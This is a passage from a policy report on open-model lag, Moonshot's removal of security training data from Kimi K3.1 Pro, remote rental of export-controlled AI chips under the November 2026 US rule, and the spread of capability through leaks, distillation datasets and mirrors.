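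Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. If it had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

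In an invented example, a closed model scores 100 on 1 January, its successor scores 110 on 1 April, and an open model scores 99 on 1 May. Raschka's method measures the lag from 1 January, which gives 120 days. Epoch AI would probably treat 99 and 100 as equal and measure from 31 March, the last day before the successor appeared, which gives 31 days. The two estimates differ by about three months because of a one-point gap that could easily be chance.

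The research firm SemiAnalysis defines catching up even more loosely. It uses a new set of benchmarks for each period and sets the best result to 100. It counts DeepSeek V3 as having matched GPT-4o in December 2024, although DeepSeek scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI accepts that its own figure may be too low because developers of open models plausibly tune them more heavily to public tests. If so, a government that relied on public benchmarks would think open models were closer to the frontier than they are.

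Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) starts from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and finds a lag of about 4.4 months. As closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

An open model that can manage a seven-hour task therefore competes with a closed one that can manage about twelve. The length of task that open models can manage also doubles faster, every 3.9 months, according to Mozilla. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but that projection is uncertain because it relies on trends from a small number of models, and Mozilla has long campaigned for openness.

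For oversight, the lag in a particular dangerous skill is more useful to know than the average lag across skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) applied Epoch AI's index to cybersecurity tests alone. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores of the closed models nearest to it: 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April. The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

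The House chairs seem to contradict Epoch AI mostly because they measured the lag at a different time. They write that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, based on a comparison of GLM-5.3 at its September release with Mythos Preview five months earlier. Epoch AI measured the lag in late October, and as with Kimi, most of the difference is the time that passed after the release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 only against other open models, so its ranking doesn't measure the gap with closed ones.

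All these figures could understate the gap to what the leading companies have built. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that closed developers may have had better models they did not release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an open model, Kimi K3, although the original developer, Moonshot AI, did the training. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot gave Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. It offered the new model through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later.

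Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew, although nobody had meant to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

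To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
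| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over K3. DeepSeek's model was already available and did better than the released Kimi. The cuts therefore stopped Moonshot from setting a record among these open models, but probably kept little ability from anyone.

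The experiment was still useful because developers rarely publish results with and without such data. The modest effect fits what Casper and colleagues report about filtering. In several studies, removing material on dangerous biology from a model's initial training data sharply reduced its knowledge of the subject, though one attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering is less certain to help when harmful and useful skills overlap, as in software security, where a model that can find and fix bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

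Moonshot has said that it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison because it rests on the company's own test. Raschka's figure of 64 days doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim, since it covers general ability.

### What was already in the release

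If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a government could count and test the few dozen important releases each year and ignore the versions fine-tuned from them. If fine-tuning adds much that is new, someone could turn a harmless release into a dangerous model that nobody tests.

Most of the evidence on ordinary fine-tunes supports counting releases. Casper and colleagues cite several studies which found that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first stage of training. Pistillo and Villalobos say it is generally accepted that fine-tuning adjusts general ability without raising it much. Alpaca fits this account. Fine-tuning on 78 million tokens was enough to teach LLaMA to respond like an assistant, but its knowledge of history or chemistry came almost entirely from the trillion tokens Meta had trained it on.

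Fine-tuning can, however, produce large gains in narrow skills with relatively little computation. Pistillo and Villalobos give examples that used less than a tenth of the original computation, including Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned for mathematics. The two Kimi models are a more recent example. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, further training raised the score only from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent. On the exploit test, the same training raised the score from 33.3 to 81 per cent, even with the security data removed. The tests use different scales, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a government that had tested K3 as released and recorded it as mediocre at hacking would have badly underestimated what could be made from its weights in about three months.

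Whether K3 already had that ability depends partly on what counts as having it. Its weights were a good enough starting point that more reinforcement learning produced a model that was strong at hacking, though no one was aiming for that. But the training used a lot of computing on systems Moonshot had built for it, and few people who download a model could repeat it. The derived models most likely to go well beyond the original therefore come from well-funded companies and state agencies, and the 200,000 models on Hugging Face are mostly a lesser worry.

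Counting releases could still work if the tests allowed for this. Casper and colleagues recommend deliberately modifying open models when evaluating them, so that the result reflects what others could turn them into. Suppose a tester in July had given K3 $10,000 worth of extra training on security tasks and its score had stayed near 33 per cent. Officials could then have ignored small fine-tunes and watched only for organisations able to spend far more. If the score had jumped to 70 per cent, they would have had to assume that anyone with $10,000 could get the same result. The tester would also have to repeat the test as training methods improve, because the July weights will still be in circulation when a cheaper method appears.

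## How much computing power is rented out of sight

The further training that made Kimi K3 so much better at hacking took more computing power than most people who download a model can afford. A developer can rent that much computing power without owning any chips, so an official who counts chip shipments may never learn who is using the chips.

### From the chip maker to the tenant

Suppose a chip maker sells 1,000 advanced chips to a server seller, which builds them into 125 servers of eight chips each. A broker in Singapore buys the servers. It needs somewhere to put them, so it leases space, power and cooling from the owner of a data centre in Malaysia. The broker then rents time on the servers, over the internet, to a tenant in Shanghai, which uses them to train a model. The tenant can sublet any time it doesn't need. (One firm often does several of these jobs. The largest cloud companies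 own the building and the servers and deal with tenants themselves.)

Export paperwork records the movement of goods, so in this example it would show the chip maker, the server seller, the broker and an address in Malaysia. The rental contract may be signed months later, and only data crosses a border under it. The broker can take on a new tenant every month without moving a server. An inspector who found all 125 servers in the building would know that nobody had smuggled them into China, but would learn nothing about the company in Shanghai.

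On paper, exporters long needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in a data centre abroad, but the same company could rent identical chips without permission. Before 2007, banks had a similar choice between holding loans themselves and sponsoring a conduit to hold them.

### The tenants that are known

Much of the public evidence comes from a few news reports, which Tan (2026) brings together in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science.

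A month later the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. That is $80,000 a chip, enough for about three years of continuous use at $3 an hour, so Tencent was probably securing long-term capacity.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Tan stresses that the rentals were legal under American law as it stood in May 2026, and would have been legal even if the data centres had been in the United States.

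Nobody has published a total. The INF Tech and Tencent deals together cover 17,300 chips, but the total must be higher because that figure excludes Alibaba and ByteDance. Tan cites a projection that South-East Asia's data-centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and writes that much of the computing will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, but gives no percentage. Even less is known about rentals inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably happen, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

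The US Bureau of Industry and Security did not quantify the practice either when it announced its rule on rented chips in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Published estimates of each country's share of computing power don't fill the gap if they count chips by location, because a chip in Indonesia used all day by a Shanghai company would count as Indonesian.

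The China AI Power Report Act, which two senators introduced in August, might help. It would have the Commerce and State departments assess China's chips, data centres and computing capacity every year for three years, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The assessment would be far more useful if it included the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

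### Megaspeed

Finding out where chips went can take years even when investigators have a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links to an investigation whose headline puts sales to China at over $7 billion. The first figure covers all the deals, so the two may be compatible, but neither comes from an official.

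The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which suggests that the government's own records were not enough to trace the chips. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

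The joint statement describes an orderly handover of Commerce's inquiry, but press accounts are less flattering. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, and adds that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026. All three accounts could be true, since the lawyer could have complained before the Justice Department took over.

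Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026) in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

The American investigation is about whether restricted chips were diverted to places the law did not allow. If Megaspeed had kept every chip in South-East Asia and rented them all to Chinese companies, the renting itself would have been legal at the time. The two departments report that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Those cases involve smuggled goods, so they can't be used to estimate how much computing power is rented lawfully.

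### Whether Commerce could regulate renting

The Commerce Department said in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but could not download. On this reasoning, an export requires something controlled to leave the country, such as a machine, a program or technical knowledge, but a customer who rents computing power receives only the results of a calculation.

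Congress could change this by redefining "export". The House passed a bill to do so in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House passed a revised version, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would treat remote access to controlled chips as an export, whether the chips were abroad or in the United States. It would let Commerce punish cloud companies that broke its rules, but would not require it to write any. On 17 November, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentioned a bill, presumably this one, that was still pending in the Senate. Unless the Senate passes the Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 along with the distillation bills.

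In June, two House members proposed a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). An earlier proposal to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers had stalled.

Tan points out that Commerce could also, without relying on Congress, attach conditions to chip exports, including conditions on whom the buyer later served. This would work only abroad, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export.

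The department had begun to use that power before November. A licensing rule for certain chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, required buyers to check their customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Commerce later issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Its announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created an opening for sales to these companies. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the opening lasted about a year and that it was unclear how many chips were shipped in that time. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

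### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips throughout because a presidential order instructed agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

The rule regulates chips, not contracts to rent computing power. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies certain customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. TPP is the measure of chip power that the export controls already used. Officials decide applications case by case.

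A data centre can also need a licence without acquiring new chips. Suppose one in Thailand bought its chips to serve Thai banks and now wants to rent most of them to a Shanghai laboratory. If this takes it over the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the old opinion on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it.

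The rule also covers chips inside servers built in other countries. Some export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this one does not.

These customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Beijing company's subsidiaries in Singapore or Dubai are covered, even if newly registered. Data centres and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

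To prevent operators from splitting up a large supply, the rule adds up computing across "linked data centres", which are sites that an operator networks to share work and data as one. If a Chinese company rents 8 million TPP at each of two linked sites, the total is 16 million and it needs a licence. If the sites work separately, neither passes the threshold. Developers can sometimes spread training over many sites, so officials may have to revise this definition as the technology changes.

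Some data centres were already above the threshold when the rule appeared. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving those customers. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is weaker for a company that already has all the American chips it wants.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents the computing power, because the government sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

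The legal dispute isn't over. The rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster describes those claims as contestable. An operator that signed a seven-year contract relying on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest them.

### What 12 million TPP can train

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824, and the threshold is equivalent to

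12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed for a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they perform

760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same chips would reach about three weeks later. Renting them for a year would cost about $13 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. A tenant could therefore train a model almost large enough for Europe to presume systemic risk without its landlord needing a licence under this part of the American rule.

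The number of operations also depends on their precision. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, though its TPP stays the same. A developer that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, at the same 40 per cent utilisation, could get almost 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations from the same chips in a year, well over the European threshold.

The B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H100. It performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so only about 333 of them are needed to reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips come to about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold, if they perform like B200s. Both deals would need a licence if they began today.

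The table shows how long each group of chips would take to do a given amount of computation at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed. The model sizes are the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. The distilled student is the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of Claude's text.

| Training run | FLOP | 760 H100s (at the threshold) | 2,300 B200s (INF Tech) | 15,000 B200s (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
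| Distilled student | 7.7 × 10²² | 3 days | 10 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | 32 days | 5 days |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 55 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years | 1 year | 8 weeks |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years | 18 months | 12 weeks |

These times are for a single successful run. A developer also needs computing power for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, which together usually take much more than the final run. Nothing published shows that INF Tech or Tencent trained models of these sizes on the rented chips.

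The table still casts doubt on one argument against controls. Tan reports the view that INF Tech's chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too few to train new ones. That may be true of the newest American models, whose developers use far more chips. But 2,300 chips could complete the final training run for a model like Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, in about a month. A start-up that already knew how to train a strong open model could therefore rent enough computing power to do so.

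The threshold hardly matters for distillation, because a tenant with 760 H100s could train the student model in the first row in three days. The rule is much better suited to slowing reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right about how much reinforcement learning now matters, limiting large rentals could have a considerable effect.

### What the rule still misses

The clearest gap in the rules is for tenants that use less than 12 million TPP. Its size depends partly on whether officials apply that threshold to each tenant or to all tenants combined, which the law firms' summaries leave open. Morrison Foerster writes of computing supplied to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley's alert refers to "an entity". Suppose a data centre has twenty unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each. Each tenant uses about 8 million TPP, and together they use about 158 million. The data centre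 would need a licence only if officials added the tenants together.

The new test doesn't apply to companies headquartered outside the listed countries, however much computing they rent. The rule is meant to limit China and the other embargoed countries, so it doesn't measure rented computing in general. If a company in India or the Gulf rented 15,000 B200s and built a model with dangerous abilities, this test wouldn't require a report. The test also reveals little about front companies. The rule covers indirect supply, so it applies to a front that rents for a Chinese laboratory, but only if the landlord or the exporter knows about the arrangement. Tan notes that shell companies can hide who owns a tenant.

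The rule also seems not to cover renting inside the United States, because it applies to exports. Tan warned six months earlier that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with both, which is the best argument for passing it even now that the rule is in force. Chinese companies that moved to American data centres would at least be easier for the government to watch.

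The licence requirement doesn't apply to customers running commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. These systems are a large part of the business of some Chinese internet companies. But the same chips can often train a language model, and cloud providers generally say that they don't monitor what their customers run, partly for privacy. A provider that relies on the exemption may have little more than the customer's word about how the chips are used.

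Finally, the rule covers only chips under American control, so Chinese companies can rent out chips made in China without US approval. This may matter more later, but Chinese providers are currently too short of chips at home to export many.

Nvidia has set its own condition for overseas cloud companies, reportedly asking them to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Under that condition alone, a cloud company with annual revenue of $1 billion could still earn $490 million from Chinese tenants. At $2 per chip per hour, this would rent about 28,000 chips for a year, or 37 times as many H100s as the government's threshold allows without a licence. A cap on revenue share limits how much a data centre depends on China but does little to limit how much computing its Chinese customers get.

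### Objections from the industry

Cloud companies object to Nvidia's condition too, and one told reporters that it would "definitely hurt business". The government's rule also creates legal risk for them. Morales reported that Nvidia has warned its customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

Another complaint is that Commerce issued an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual step of asking for comments before the rule took effect. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, by which time the rule will have been in force for two months. Morrison Foerster suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how officials add up linked sites. It also advises operators to consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest. This separation might make a data centre's records clearer, but an operator could also use it to stay under the threshold.

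The wider objections, most of which Tan set out before the rule appeared, concern cost and enforcement. Data centres have to do most of the work of finding out who each tenant is, who owns it and, for the recommender exemption, what it is running. Officials then have to check this information, and the US Government Accountability Office has found that the Bureau of Industry and Security is already stretched by its work on physical chips. If the bureau needed well over a year to investigate one known buyer, it would probably struggle to check hundreds of tenants that can change every month. With few inspectors, a licence system may mostly cover the companies that come forward.

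China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and it still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets. Countries that host the data centres may resent American rules about who can use them.

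Some analysts think the United States learns more by leaving the chips available in the cloud, where its agencies might be able to see what Chinese developers are doing. This argument is reasonable for American data centres, but weaker for those in South-East Asia if Chinese companies chose them partly to avoid being seen.

The objection most likely to grow stronger is that the rule will create customers for Chinese chips. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who wants Chinese tenants now has to choose between American chips, which require a licence and background checks, and Chinese chips, which don't. For now, Chinese chips are scarce, so the owner has little choice but to use American ones. If that shortage ends, the same tenants could rent Chinese chips in the same buildings, and American export records would no longer show even the shipment.

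## What passes through universities, research exemptions and mirrored files

Universities rent advanced chips too, and AI capability also spreads through research without any sale. Developers have different degrees of control over research access, published methods and datasets, and mirrored files, though people often treat them as one channel. A developer can refuse a researcher access, but has no say over a dataset that someone else publishes and little power over the copies on mirrors.

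### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through torrents, as CyberScoop reported at the time. Torrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so every downloader can become a supplier and there is no central copy to delete. At 16 bits per weight, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which would take roughly three hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

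Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that June (US Senate, 2023), asking how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Such arrangements are still not listed in any public register, so one famous leak is weak evidence of how often weights leak this way.

Since then, developers of leading models have mostly either published the weights for everyone or kept them on their own servers. Meta published its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and allowed most commercial use. The leak may have had little to do with that decision, since the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success.

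The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required a large developer to report theft or "inadvertent release" of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the incident clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law, as described earlier, counts theft only if someone dies or is injured. Neither version would have covered LLaMA, because Meta trained the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the New York threshold.

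### Chinese universities and rented chips

Several of the eleven state-linked Chinese entities mentioned earlier are universities or research institutes. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) found the entities by reading more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases for a Reuters investigation, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end*. Four of the entities named Amazon's cloud service, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries.

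Most of the amounts given were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, that would rent an eight-chip server for about ten weeks. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. At the length Lambert assumed for exchanges with Claude, that is at most 4,000 exchanges, far fewer than in the distillation campaigns. Zhejiang Lab planned a purchase but did not complete it.

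The University of Science and Technology of China wanted far more. Its institute in Suzhou sought 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the total is

4,000 × 312 × 16 ≈ 20 million TPP

The American rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in under eight months. A company in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used. The servers might have been abroad, where the new rule could apply, or already in China.

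Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* reported in April 2024 that Chinese universities and institutes had also obtained banned chips through resellers. Both investigations are now old, and what an institution requested in a tender may differ from what it received. The newer evidence, such as the Tencent and INF Tech deals, mostly concerns companies. Nobody has published a figure for how much computing Chinese universities rent today.

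### Alpaca and s1

People can use a published method without anyone's further agreement, whereas access requires a developer or a cloud provider to agree to something. Stanford's *Alpaca* was an early example of how cheap such a method can be. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to produce 52,000 more for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

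The five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. With only 179 comparisons, the true rate of preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 58 per cent. The tasks, such as writing emails, tested style more than knowledge. Alpaca also got the capital of Tanzania wrong. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. But they published the data and the recipe, knowing that this would also show "bad actors" what was feasible.

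Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did something similar for reasoning with far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They discarded faulty examples and questions that Alibaba's Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they selected 1,000 across 50 subjects, mostly by random sampling that favoured longer reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. It cost "a few tens of dollars", according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and used about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European threshold for systemic risk.

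They also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software suppressed the stop marker and inserted the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning and often corrected itself.

| Model | AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | MATH500 (contest problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
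| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with "Wait" | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

On the AIME contest, which has only 30 problems, the number of correct answers rose from 8 to 17. On science questions, s1 scored well below o1-preview.

The few dollars paid for only part of the ability. Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 training answers were correct, which suggests that the student model learned how to approach a problem more than it learned new facts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of over 150 studies and reports, write that so few examples work only when the skill is already within the original model's reach. Alibaba had paid to develop that original model. The few dollars also exclude the cost of generating 59,000 answers and of the experiments that led to the final recipe.

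### Reasoning data anyone can download

Anyone repeating this work no longer has to collect the examples themselves. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces two widely used 2025 datasets to open Chinese models. Bespoke-Stratos-17k has about 16,700 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, all with checked answers. OpenThoughts3-1.2M has 1.2 million examples generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, without such checks.

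Some newer collections are very large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November release of open-source models, comes with 4.46 terabytes of mathematical reasoning data and 3.28 terabytes for code. At roughly four bytes a token, the mathematics alone would exceed a trillion tokens, over twice the highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax had taken from Claude by February. But size is a poor guide to the data's value, since the collection includes rewritten text and dialogue. The release's dataset summary lists contents and sizes but no teacher models.

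Other 2026 papers do name their teacher models. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write reasoning for its training questions, then released the two models fine-tuned on the results. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions with the correct answers and had it summarise the steps between them, which produced 2,408 usable examples without access to the model's hidden reasoning. Such summaries are probably poorer training material, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in their own tests, but hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop it from explaining an answer.

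When the teacher model is open, researchers can also use the original form of distillation, which uses the teacher's full probabilities. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes doing this with a small Qwen3 model as the teacher and 536,258 examples from Nvidia's public Nemotron dataset as the text.

Any count that relies on the teacher's developer misses people who use published datasets. Google could have seen the requests that the s1 team sent to Gemini, but someone who downloads the resulting dataset sends Google nothing. The origin also becomes harder to trace as people mix datasets. *ZGCM-1* (2026) combined open datasets with its own distilled examples and kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples. Li and colleagues want every release to report its teacher, filters and lineage, preferably for each example. That would help officials, and help scientists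 explain why a model improved, but it wouldn't show who had downloaded the data. There is no public figure for how much ability spreads this way.

### What mirrors do

Many mirrors regularly check the original site for new versions. Researchers have ordinary reasons to run them. A university can download a 500-gigabyte model once and serve it to hundreds of students over the campus network, which is much faster than having each of them fetch it from another continent. A mirror can also serve people whose government or employer blocks the original site. It also preserves data that published work depends on. If the host deletes a dataset used in a paper, nobody can check the result without a copy.

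GitLink, a Chinese code-sharing site, hosts a copy of Stanford's Alpaca repository, including the team's account of how it generated its data. Stanford shut down Alpaca's public demonstration in 2023 because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but anyone could still follow the published method. LLaMA is a harder case than Alpaca, because Stanford wanted its method to stay public, while Meta had meant to restrict LLaMA's weights and could not recall them.

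A hypothetical example shows why withdrawing a released model rarely works. Suppose 1,000 people download a model on its first day and ten of them put copies online. The developer then finds a serious problem and deletes the original. If each of the ten has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to delete their copy, the chance that all of them do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Even then, the other 990 people would still have their private copies.

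Operators of mirrors have few duties. Under New York's amended RAISE Act, companies that only host models developed by others are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the provider that first places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a distributor covers whoever passes on an AI system but doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a site that only hosts copies of weights probably isn't a distributor.

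Nobody seems to have counted mirrored models, and a count would need careful interpretation because a mirror mainly adds to the spread of a capability when the original is blocked or gone. While the original is still online, a mirror mostly gives people faster access to something they could already get.

### Where the research exemptions stop

The preamble to the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, says the law should respect "freedom of science" and not undermine research and development. The Act therefore exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market. The July 2026 amendments kept both exemptions, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

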